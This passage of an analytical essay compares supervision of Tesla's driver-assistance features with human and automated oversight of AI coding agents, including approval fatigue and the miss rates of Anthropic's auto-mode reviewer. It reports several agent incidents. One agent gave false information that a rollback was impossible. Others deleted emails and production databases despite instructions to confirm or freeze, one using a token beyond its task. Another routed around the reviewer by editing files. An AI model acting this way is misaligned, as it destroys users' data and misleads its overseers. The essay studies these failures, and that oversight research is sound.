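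The agent then gave Lemkin false information that a rollback to an earlier version was impossible. The rollback worked when he tried it, he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode, Fortune (2025) reported.

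Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks. It worked well and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026, she used it on her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails in bulk without asking.

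Yue noticed while it was happening. Screenshots described by Willison (2026) show her asking the agent what it was doing as it ran one command after another. "I couldn't stop it from my phone", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she ran to the Mac mini running the agent. It stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer, as she later told the agent (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

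This is the closest case to Summon, since Yue was supervising from a distance by phone. She did better than the users in the snow, because she saw the problem and tried to intervene. But Summon stops the car when the user releases the button or the connection drops, while Yue could only send the agent more messages, and the deletions continued despite them.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* dates the case to 24 April 2026.

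To do that, the agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for everything in the company's Railway account. It took the agent one command and nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database and its backups.

Crane does not say whether anyone was watching the agent. Within ten minutes he had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping its customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the lost data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

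Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers, while Railway's Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both accept that this token allowed far more than managing domains required. Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion sent by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

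Crane also published what he calls the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent wrote this afterwards, when Crane asked for an explanation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

These cases can't show how often agents do this kind of damage. They became known because the people affected posted about them. NHTSA could compare 159 incidents with millions of Summon sessions, but nobody has published a comparable count of agent runs. The cases do show how the deletions were possible. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Yue had asked for confirmation, and PocketOS had written project rules for the agent. These were all instructions to a language model, and the systems that held the data accepted the agents' commands anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

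### What limited the damage

In the snow crashes, both layers of protection failed. The software missed the blocked camera, and the user didn't stop the car. The crashes damaged parked cars, but the damage was small because Summon moves the car slowly and keeps it off public roads. A car moving at 5 km/h has a hundredth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h.

A separate NHTSA investigation suggests how much those limits matter. It concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance system for ordinary roads, and its failure to warn drivers when glare or fog blinds the cameras. Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* reports that the investigation involves nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 NHTSA moved it to the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software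 Updates* (2026). The two features differ too much for a strict comparison, but both have had trouble detecting when a camera's view is poor, and the consequences were much worse at road speed. Summon's limits don't guarantee safety, since even a slow car can crush a child, and Tesla warns that inattention can cause serious injury or death.

An agent has no comparable physical limit. The most damage it can do depends on its credentials (the passwords, tokens and logged-in accounts it can use) and the systems they let it reach. Neither its assigned task nor its running time reliably predicts that damage. The PocketOS agent was working on a test copy when it deleted the real data, and it removed three months of bookings in nine seconds. Zhou's agent worked for seven hours and produced three pull requests.

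Supervision still matters when damage builds up gradually. Yue's inbox lost emails in batches, so a working stop button would have saved some of them. The PocketOS deletion was a single command, so a watcher with only a stop button would have had almost no time to press it. A confirmation step before the command could have helped, as could a token that worked only for domains.

An agent's limits are also harder for users to see than Summon's. Summon's app draws a blue circle on the map to show how far the phone may be from the car, and Tesla sets the same limit for everyone. Crane didn't know what the PocketOS token could do until the agent used it. Tokens like that tend to pile up on a developer's computer, and a decision made months earlier about web domains can determine how much damage an agent's mistake does.

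Narrower credentials would not have prevented every case. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata) is the engineer Alexey Grigorev's account of deploying changes to a website with Claude Code in February 2026. The agent wiped the production systems of his course platform, including two and a half years of students' submissions and the automatic snapshots. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which meant the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Deploying a website requires access to the live system, so some of the risk was inherent in the task. Amazon's support staff restored the database in about 24 hours.

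Desktop control makes the limit even harder to judge because the agent works through applications where the user is already logged in. Cross reports that Gemini can read login codes in messaging apps. These codes are meant to keep out anyone who has only the password. If a user chooses "Always allow", the permission carries over to later tasks, so Gemini's access can grow without further prompts. Three days before Google's launch, Apple split one broad permission for controlling a Mac into two in a test version of its operating system. According to Cross, users can now limit an agent to particular applications or folders. This is closer to Summon's blue circle, but users have to set the limits themselves.

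## How people's checking changes with use

Lane-change alerts, stop buttons and permission prompts help only if the person in charge pays attention, and people pay attention differently after a month than on the first day. Researchers have filmed drivers getting used to driver assistance, and companies that sell coding agents have counted how their users answer prompts. Vigilance decrement in drivers and approval fatigue in agent users develop differently, so the two sets of results should not be treated as evidence of the same kind of complacency.

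### Watching a road and answering a prompt

Vigilance decrement begins when the car handles mile after mile, nothing on the road needs a response, and the driver's mind wanders. When a hazard appears, the driver may notice it late. Even a driver who looks up in time has lost track of the surrounding traffic and has to work out what is happening before acting. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, first encountered the problem in the 1980s. In The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, she compares automation's effect on attention to "giving people a sedative". The problem gets worse as the system improves, because a driver who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to look for one.

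Approval fatigue begins when users get too many approval prompts. At first, the user stops work to read each command, finds it harmless and approves it. After a few hundred prompts, the user has learned that the answer is nearly always yes and that reading only delays it. From then on, the user approves commands without reading them, including dangerous ones, which appear in the same box with the button in the same place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes people who "stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

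In the log, a fatigued user's mistaken approval looks like any other approval. Approval fatigue and the vigilance decrement also need opposite remedies. Fewer prompts should relieve approval fatigue, but giving a driver even less to do would make the vigilance decrement worse.

### Drivers over their first month

Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, crashed his own Tesla while using Full Self-Driving. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (2026), he cites a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with adaptive cruise control. This feature keeps a chosen speed and following distance but does not steer. Krikorian doesn't name the paper, and the closest published match is weaker than his description suggests.

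That match is in *Rinse and repeat*, a study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024). The researchers lent 29 Boston-area volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks and filmed them on highways. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane. Among the first ten drivers, the odds of handling a phone with cruise control on were 5.95 times as high in the second fortnight as in the first, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.75 to 20.3. However, the same drivers' odds of handling a phone while driving manually also rose, by a factor of 3.96. In the second fortnight, they used cruise control for a combined 0.9 hours and handled a phone for 1.1% of that time, or about 36 seconds. Their odds ratio for Pilot Assist was 6.57, but its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1,065.

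An earlier IIHS study is the other possible basis for the "six times" figure. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reported that ten people driving a Range Rover Evoque were more likely to look at or pick up a phone when using adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and that this tendency grew substantially with familiarity. IIHS later found coding errors in the Volvo half of the study, and it left the Evoque results out of the corrected paper because nobody had rechecked them in the same way. *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), a separate analysis of ten drivers, found that electronics use and hands-free driving, taken together, increased more with cruise control than without it, but phone manipulation by itself increased only in manual driving. "Six times"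 is therefore a poor general figure for the effect of adaptive cruise control on drivers.

The evidence is better for systems that also steer. The corrected version of *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten Volvo drivers became more disengaged the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, their disengagement was no higher than in manual driving. The 29-driver study extends this to two more groups. The table gives the share of time each group spent on visual-manual activities, such as using a phone or screen, eating and grooming.

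| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted by the end, which is consistent with growing trust in the system. Group B's 24.7% in the last column is tentative because it comes from about 36 minutes of driving. Group A's increase on this combined measure falls just short of statistical significance. Reagan and colleagues add that some drivers tried the system warily and then stopped using it, which probably exaggerated the contrast with manual driving.

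Group C, which supplies most of the hours, doesn't fit the pattern of slow habituation. Its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist from the start, which suggests that some people don't need a month of practice before they look away. These drivers did more highway driving, their training put more emphasis on the system's benefits, and their cars had newer software, so it isn't clear from the study which of these differences mattered.

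Tesla drivers adapted in a way that resembles approval fatigue. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers adjust to a system's safeguards. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports the results for 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Model 3 for a month. When the steering-wheel sensor detected no hands, the car displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel slightly.

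Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the system and how little they had to do to keep its warnings from escalating. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders than before. Counting only escalated warnings would have made these drivers appear to be improving. Not every driver learned to avoid escalation, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked someone out.

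Watching the road isn't always enough either. Mikael Ljung Aust, a driver-behaviour specialist at Volvo Cars, tested employees on a track with alerts that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Almost 30% still let the car drive into an object. They told him afterwards that they had seen it and had trusted the car to deal with it, The Irish Times reports. Inattention therefore can't explain these collisions. The drivers relied on the car until it was too late to intervene.

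Some experiments, however, suggest that drivers don't always check less with use. In an on-road test of 30 drivers, summarised by Driving Research, supervising a Level 2 system took more mental effort than driving manually, and six weeks of practice reduced that effort only on the simpler of two interstates. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulator Study Found That Drivers Directed More Attention to the Road Ahead* (2022) reports that drivers watched the road more as they gained experience with cooperative adaptive cruise control. People on a chosen test route or in a simulator know what the researchers want from them, and may behave better than they would on their own commute. Regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot were more likely than users of ProPILOT Assist to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, and IIHS's *Despite warnings,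 many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed to the difference.

In the most extreme cases, drivers fall asleep. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in 2026 NBC News identified 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the same 43 videos slightly more loosely, as showing owners asleep or otherwise distracted, and adds that NBC found 13 citations issued to drivers in California.

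The videos are good evidence that the behaviour exists, assuming most are genuine, but they can't show how common it is. Nobody knows how many trips they came from, people post what is unusual, and most sleeping drivers presumably have nobody filming them. In *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), Raja Krishnamoorthi's office asks the regulator what Tesla has told it about how often this happens.

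One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away", he said. He seems to be describing a decision based on how good he thinks the car is, and a study of fading attention wouldn't capture that.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of coding agents approve almost every permission request. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code's permission prompts in early 2026, and by August Anthropic put it at 97%. For Amazon's Kiro, Giri and Raina report 97.1% over one week of interactive command-line sessions, in which the agent asked before 15.8% of its tool calls. Both companies produced these figures themselves and used them to argue for an automatic reviewer.

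Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests that users click reflexively. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may be clicking reflexively, but the approval rate is weak evidence of it.

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that dangerous prompts arrive at random, and that a user sees 50 prompts every working day. The 50 is plausible. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so 50 a day would mean one prompt roughly every five minutes. The average gap between dangerous prompts is then

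1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 working days, or four weeks.

The chance that *n* prompts in a row are all harmless is 0.999^*n*, which gives:

| Period | Prompts | Chance of meeting no dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 95% |
| Four weeks | 1,000 | 37% |
| Twelve weeks | 3,000 | 5% |

Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A conscientious user then spends about eight minutes a day reading prompts, or nearly three hours for each dangerous one. On 19 days out of 20 the user finds no danger, and a colleague who approved everything without reading it would have been just as safe and slightly faster. Users may not learn even from approving a dangerous command, if it leaks a password and nobody finds out for months.

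Skipping the reading is sometimes reasonable. Three hours of reading isn't worth it if the damage from a typical bad command takes ten minutes to repair, but it is if the command deletes a production database. A user who has stopped reading can't tell which kind of command is on the screen.

An approval rate reveals little about whether a user would catch a dangerous command. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only that command approves 99.9% of them, while someone who never reads approves 100%. Actual users refuse around 30 in 1,000, so if that assumption is roughly right, most of their refusals have nothing to do with danger. The agent may have picked the wrong file, or the user may have changed their mind. A user who refuses the dangerous command and 29 unhelpful ones has a 97% approval rate, the same as a user who refuses 30 at random and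 has a 3% chance of catching the dangerous one.

Giri and Raina report that in a week of internal use, Amazon's automatic reviewer handled about 97% of the actions it reviewed without asking the user, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The match with customers' 97.1% is partly coincidence, because the reviewer examined different actions from the ones customers saw. Still, few people would take the reviewer's 97% as evidence that it wasn't checking the actions.

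The contrast with plans somewhat supports Anthropic's case, because it shows that people don't agree to whatever an agent puts in front of them. But a plan is written in ordinary language before the work starts, and a user can object to its scope, method or order. A request to run the tests offers much less to object to. We can't call a 3% refusal rate too low without knowing how many requests users should have refused.

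The rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Refusals more than halved, which could reflect growing fatigue or an agent that proposed fewer bad actions. Anthropic's own experiment with planted dangerous commands gives more direct evidence of fatigue, because paid testers caught fewer of them as they reviewed more prompts.

### Experienced users let go more and interrupt more

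Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, looks at what people do over months of use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions, both in Claude Code and through the interface that other companies use to build on its models. For those companies' agents it could only examine tool calls one at a time, because it had no reliable way to link them into sessions. The findings about supervision therefore come from Claude Code. jc-aiwiki lists the main ones:

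| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, for users with 750 or more |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5%, at about 10 sessions | About 9%, for experienced users |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | Little change |

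A turn is the time the agent works before it stops. The first two rows compare newer users with more experienced ones, and the other two compare dates. Only about one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, so the near-doubling applies to a small fraction of use.

The longest turns grew smoothly and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users had been giving its models less freedom than the models could handle, and it describes "a steady accumulation of trust". It bases this view partly on a comparison with tests by METR, an independent evaluator, which put the model's limit at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The study warns, in a passage that Ftrain quotes, that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is how long the task would take a human, while the turn length is how long the agent ran.

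The results could mean that experienced users have become complacent and stopped checking, or that they have stopped approving routine steps and now step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic favours the second reading, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* repeats it.

The interruptions count against simple complacency. People who had stopped looking would interrupt less, and experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often. But a user who gets prompts can object by refusing one, whereas a user on full auto-approval has to interrupt. Some of the increase may be the same objections in a different form. At a refusal rate of 3% per prompt, and treating prompts as independent, the chance of at least one refusal in a turn is:

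- with three prompts, 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9%
- with ten prompts, 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

A user who interrupts 9% of turns therefore objects about as often as one who is prompted three times a turn, and much less often than one who is prompted ten times. Supervision could have increased or decreased as interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns, depending on how many prompts auto-approval replaced.

The most experienced users may have differed from everyone else on their first day. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, as Anthropic notes under its chart, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in mid-February had to start about five a day, weekends included. Anthropic also acknowledges that the product required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting it to their taste once they knew it. Both points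 weaken the inference that experience caused the 40% figure, though not the figure itself.

Users should step in less when an agent makes fewer mistakes, so a drop in interventions doesn't prove complacency. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

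Some of the supervision starts with the agent. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification about twice as often as people interrupt it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't prevent confident mistakes, such as when PocketOS's agent guessed that a deletion would affect only the test environment.

On balance, the second reading better describes what users do, since people who interrupt one turn in eleven are still involved. But they may not be good at stopping harm. A user who interrupts because the agent is building the wrong feature may still miss a command that deletes a backup, or see it only after it has run.

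How much the driving research applies probably depends on how long the agent's turn lasts. The median turn is 45 seconds, which leaves little time for attention to fade. A 45-minute turn is more like driving a long stretch of empty highway, except that the user can leave the room.

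## Monitoring the human, replacing the human's check, or confining the system

If people stop checking a system they supervise, the company that makes it can press them to pay attention, have something else do the checking, or limit the damage an unchecked mistake can do. Carmakers have mostly pressed drivers to pay attention. Developers of coding agents have lately preferred to have a second model do the checking, and several also offer a sandbox. Much of the evidence on how well these approaches work comes from the companies that chose them.

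### Pressing the driver to pay attention

Tesla's older attention check is a steering-torque sensor, which measures the slight twisting force of a hand on the wheel. If the driver ignores escalating reminders, the car ends the Autopilot session. Tesla suspends a driver's access to Autopilot after three or five of these forced disengagements, IoT World Today reports. Cars with a cabin camera also track the driver's eyes and head movement, according to Popa.

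NHTSA spent more than two years examining whether Tesla's checks were good enough. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view:

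| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

At 65 mph, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. An alert driver would normally have had time to brake in the 59 crashes in the top two rows. Where NHTSA had data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact.

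These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak engagement system with permissive operating limits. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer and switching off its own steering if they persisted. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed, so drivers could stay involved without losing the feature.

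Crash files can't show how often drivers stop paying attention, because a driver who looked up in time doesn't appear in them. The crash rate is also uncertain, because Tesla's cars mostly report crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record.

### The December 2023 recall

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The software update made visual alerts more prominent, made Autopilot simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. It also began suspending drivers who repeatedly failed to stay responsible. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, as having received the update.

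It is much less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) describes a new investigation, which the agency opened in April 2024 after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road, which a reminder to watch the road may do little to prevent. In the other five, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. NHTSA also tested updated cars and, in one test condition, could find no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began.

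The 20 crashes occurred over about four and a half months, or between four and five a month. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types between August 2022 and the end of August 2023, or about 17 a month. The later rate may be lower partly because it covers only cars that had already installed the update, which Tesla rolled out in stages, and because some reports had probably not yet arrived. A fair comparison needs the miles that updated cars drove on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for mileage, but Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2024).

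Tesla told NHTSA that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could readily reverse it. This part included a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk, which should make it easier to tell whether the automated steering is on. The setting was not the default in cars that received the update after sale. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy". The public evidence supports his doubt about the result, but it can't establish Tesla's motive.

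### What to tell a drowsy driver

A monitor also has to prompt the right response. WIRED reported that Tesla's update 2025.32.3 introduced the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD" (Full Self-Driving). In September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois congressman, objected to the message in a letter to the transportation secretary. He accepted that a car might reasonably suggest driver assistance to an alert person who briefly drifts out of lane. Suggesting it to a drowsy person was, in the words published by his office, "a fundamentally different safety question", because Full Self-Driving needs constant supervision and the car has just detected that the driver is less able to supervise.

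The message has some merit, because someone who is nodding off and intends to keep driving may be safer for the next mile if the car holds its lane. But a comfortable ride makes it easier to stay drowsy and to decide against stopping. A message telling the driver to pull over and rest would avoid that problem. Tesla could help settle the question by publishing what drivers do after they see the current message, including how many stop.

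Some regulators want to reach drivers before they start using the system. Popa reports that drivers in the Netherlands have to pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch on Full Self-Driving. That should help drivers who misunderstand their role, but it probably helps less with those who understand it and have come to trust the car.

### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's auto mode lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Anthropic reasons that the user can inspect and undo those edits through version control. Narrow rules that the user wrote earlier, such as one that allows a code formatter, still apply. The automatic reviewer checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

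The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and the contents of files and web pages, which may contain prompt injections. The reviewer judges whether the action is dangerous and, if so, whether the user authorised it. Under Anthropic's rules, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, since the user might have meant only the copies on one laptop.

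The review happens in two passes. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if a script launched the session and there is nobody to ask.

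Amazon's Kiro also returns to the user after three consecutive steps with a blocked action. Giri and Raina report that in Amazon's week of internal use, ordinary permission rules decided about 70% of actions, so the model reviewed the other 30%.

A downloaded project can't quietly change these arrangements in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the program ignores any setting in the project's settings file that would turn on auto mode or bypass mode.

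### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run, whatever the tester answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

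People stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. These figures imply that 137 commands were blocked by both and 110 by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
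| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the model reviewer missed, about 5%, so adding a person raises the total stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people too, which makes a person less useful as a backup.

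The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. That fits approval fatigue, but five out of six dangerous commands got through even near the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. Some testers may not have understood the commands, and others may have seen no reason to care.

Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and the experiment probably understated how well people check commands in their own work. The testers were working with unfamiliar code and had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who sees a command that would affect the company's customer database knows the system and has a reason to be careful. The commands were also plainly dangerous. If a subtler command would delete a folder called "old", the project's owner might know that it holds the only copy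 of something important, but the reviewer would have no way to tell. The experiment also didn't measure how harmless commands were handled, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Still, developers describe similar habits in their real work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample isn't representative and the answers are self-reported, but the results suggest that telling people about the danger won't be enough.

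A human check can also fail because the approval prompt tells the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of the 290 reports it examined to such prompts, including one that named a script but not what it would do. Even an attentive user may be unable to judge an action from a prompt like that, whereas an attentive driver can at least see the road.

### How much the reviewer misses

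Anthropic's August figure implies that auto mode missed 11% of the planted commands. Its March 2026 results are closer to ordinary work. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the reviewer let through 9 of them, or 17%. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes mistakes that nobody noticed.

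In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), tested how Claude Code handles consent. The researchers gave it 128 requests, such as cancelling "my stale job for ticket 4812", in simulated systems where other people's jobs had similar names. Its auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked about a fifth of the safe ones.

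Of those 115 misses, 51 never reached the reviewer, because auto mode doesn't review edits inside a project. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the jobs or data. The reviewer missed 70% of the actions it did examine.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the April version, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. The spread shows how much the answer depends on the question:

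| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic | Artificial attacks, after improvements to the reviewer | 7% |
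| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unsafe actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Fewer misses generally mean more false alarms. By Anthropic's figures, the quick first pass alone missed 6.6% of the 52 cases in the March tests but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate can make most blocks unjustified. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, the reviewer would correctly block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. Most false alarms do little harm, because the agent tries another way. But a user called back after repeated blocks would usually find nothing wrong, and would learn to approve the action without checking it. *Same Operation, Different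 Permission* (2026) also raises the possibility that users frustrated by false denials disable the guardrail or grant broader permissions.

A check that misses 17% is a large improvement for someone who had been running an agent with no checks, but Anthropic calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes in person seems to conflict with an experiment in which people caught 13.6%. The two can be reconciled if the person reviews a few important changes, knows the system and has a personal stake in the outcome, which is a very different job from clicking through prompts all afternoon.

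### Flagged sessions in real use

Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to sharing data. A model then graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

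These are shares of flagged sessions, and they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, with serious unintended harm in 10, and the monitoring might flag all 10. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions, the manual share is 10 in 159, or 6.3%. If it flags 407 harmless auto-mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked attempt looks suspicious, the auto-mode share is 10 in 417, or 2.4%. Anthropic's post does not give the flagging rates needed to rule this out.

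Users also choose their mode. Someone may switch to manual approval because they are about to change a live system, which would concentrate risky work in that mode. But people may leave auto-mode sessions running for longer, with more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison is evidence in auto mode's favour, but it doesn't show that switching to auto mode cuts a given user's risk by more than half.

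### Google gives up on the attentive driver

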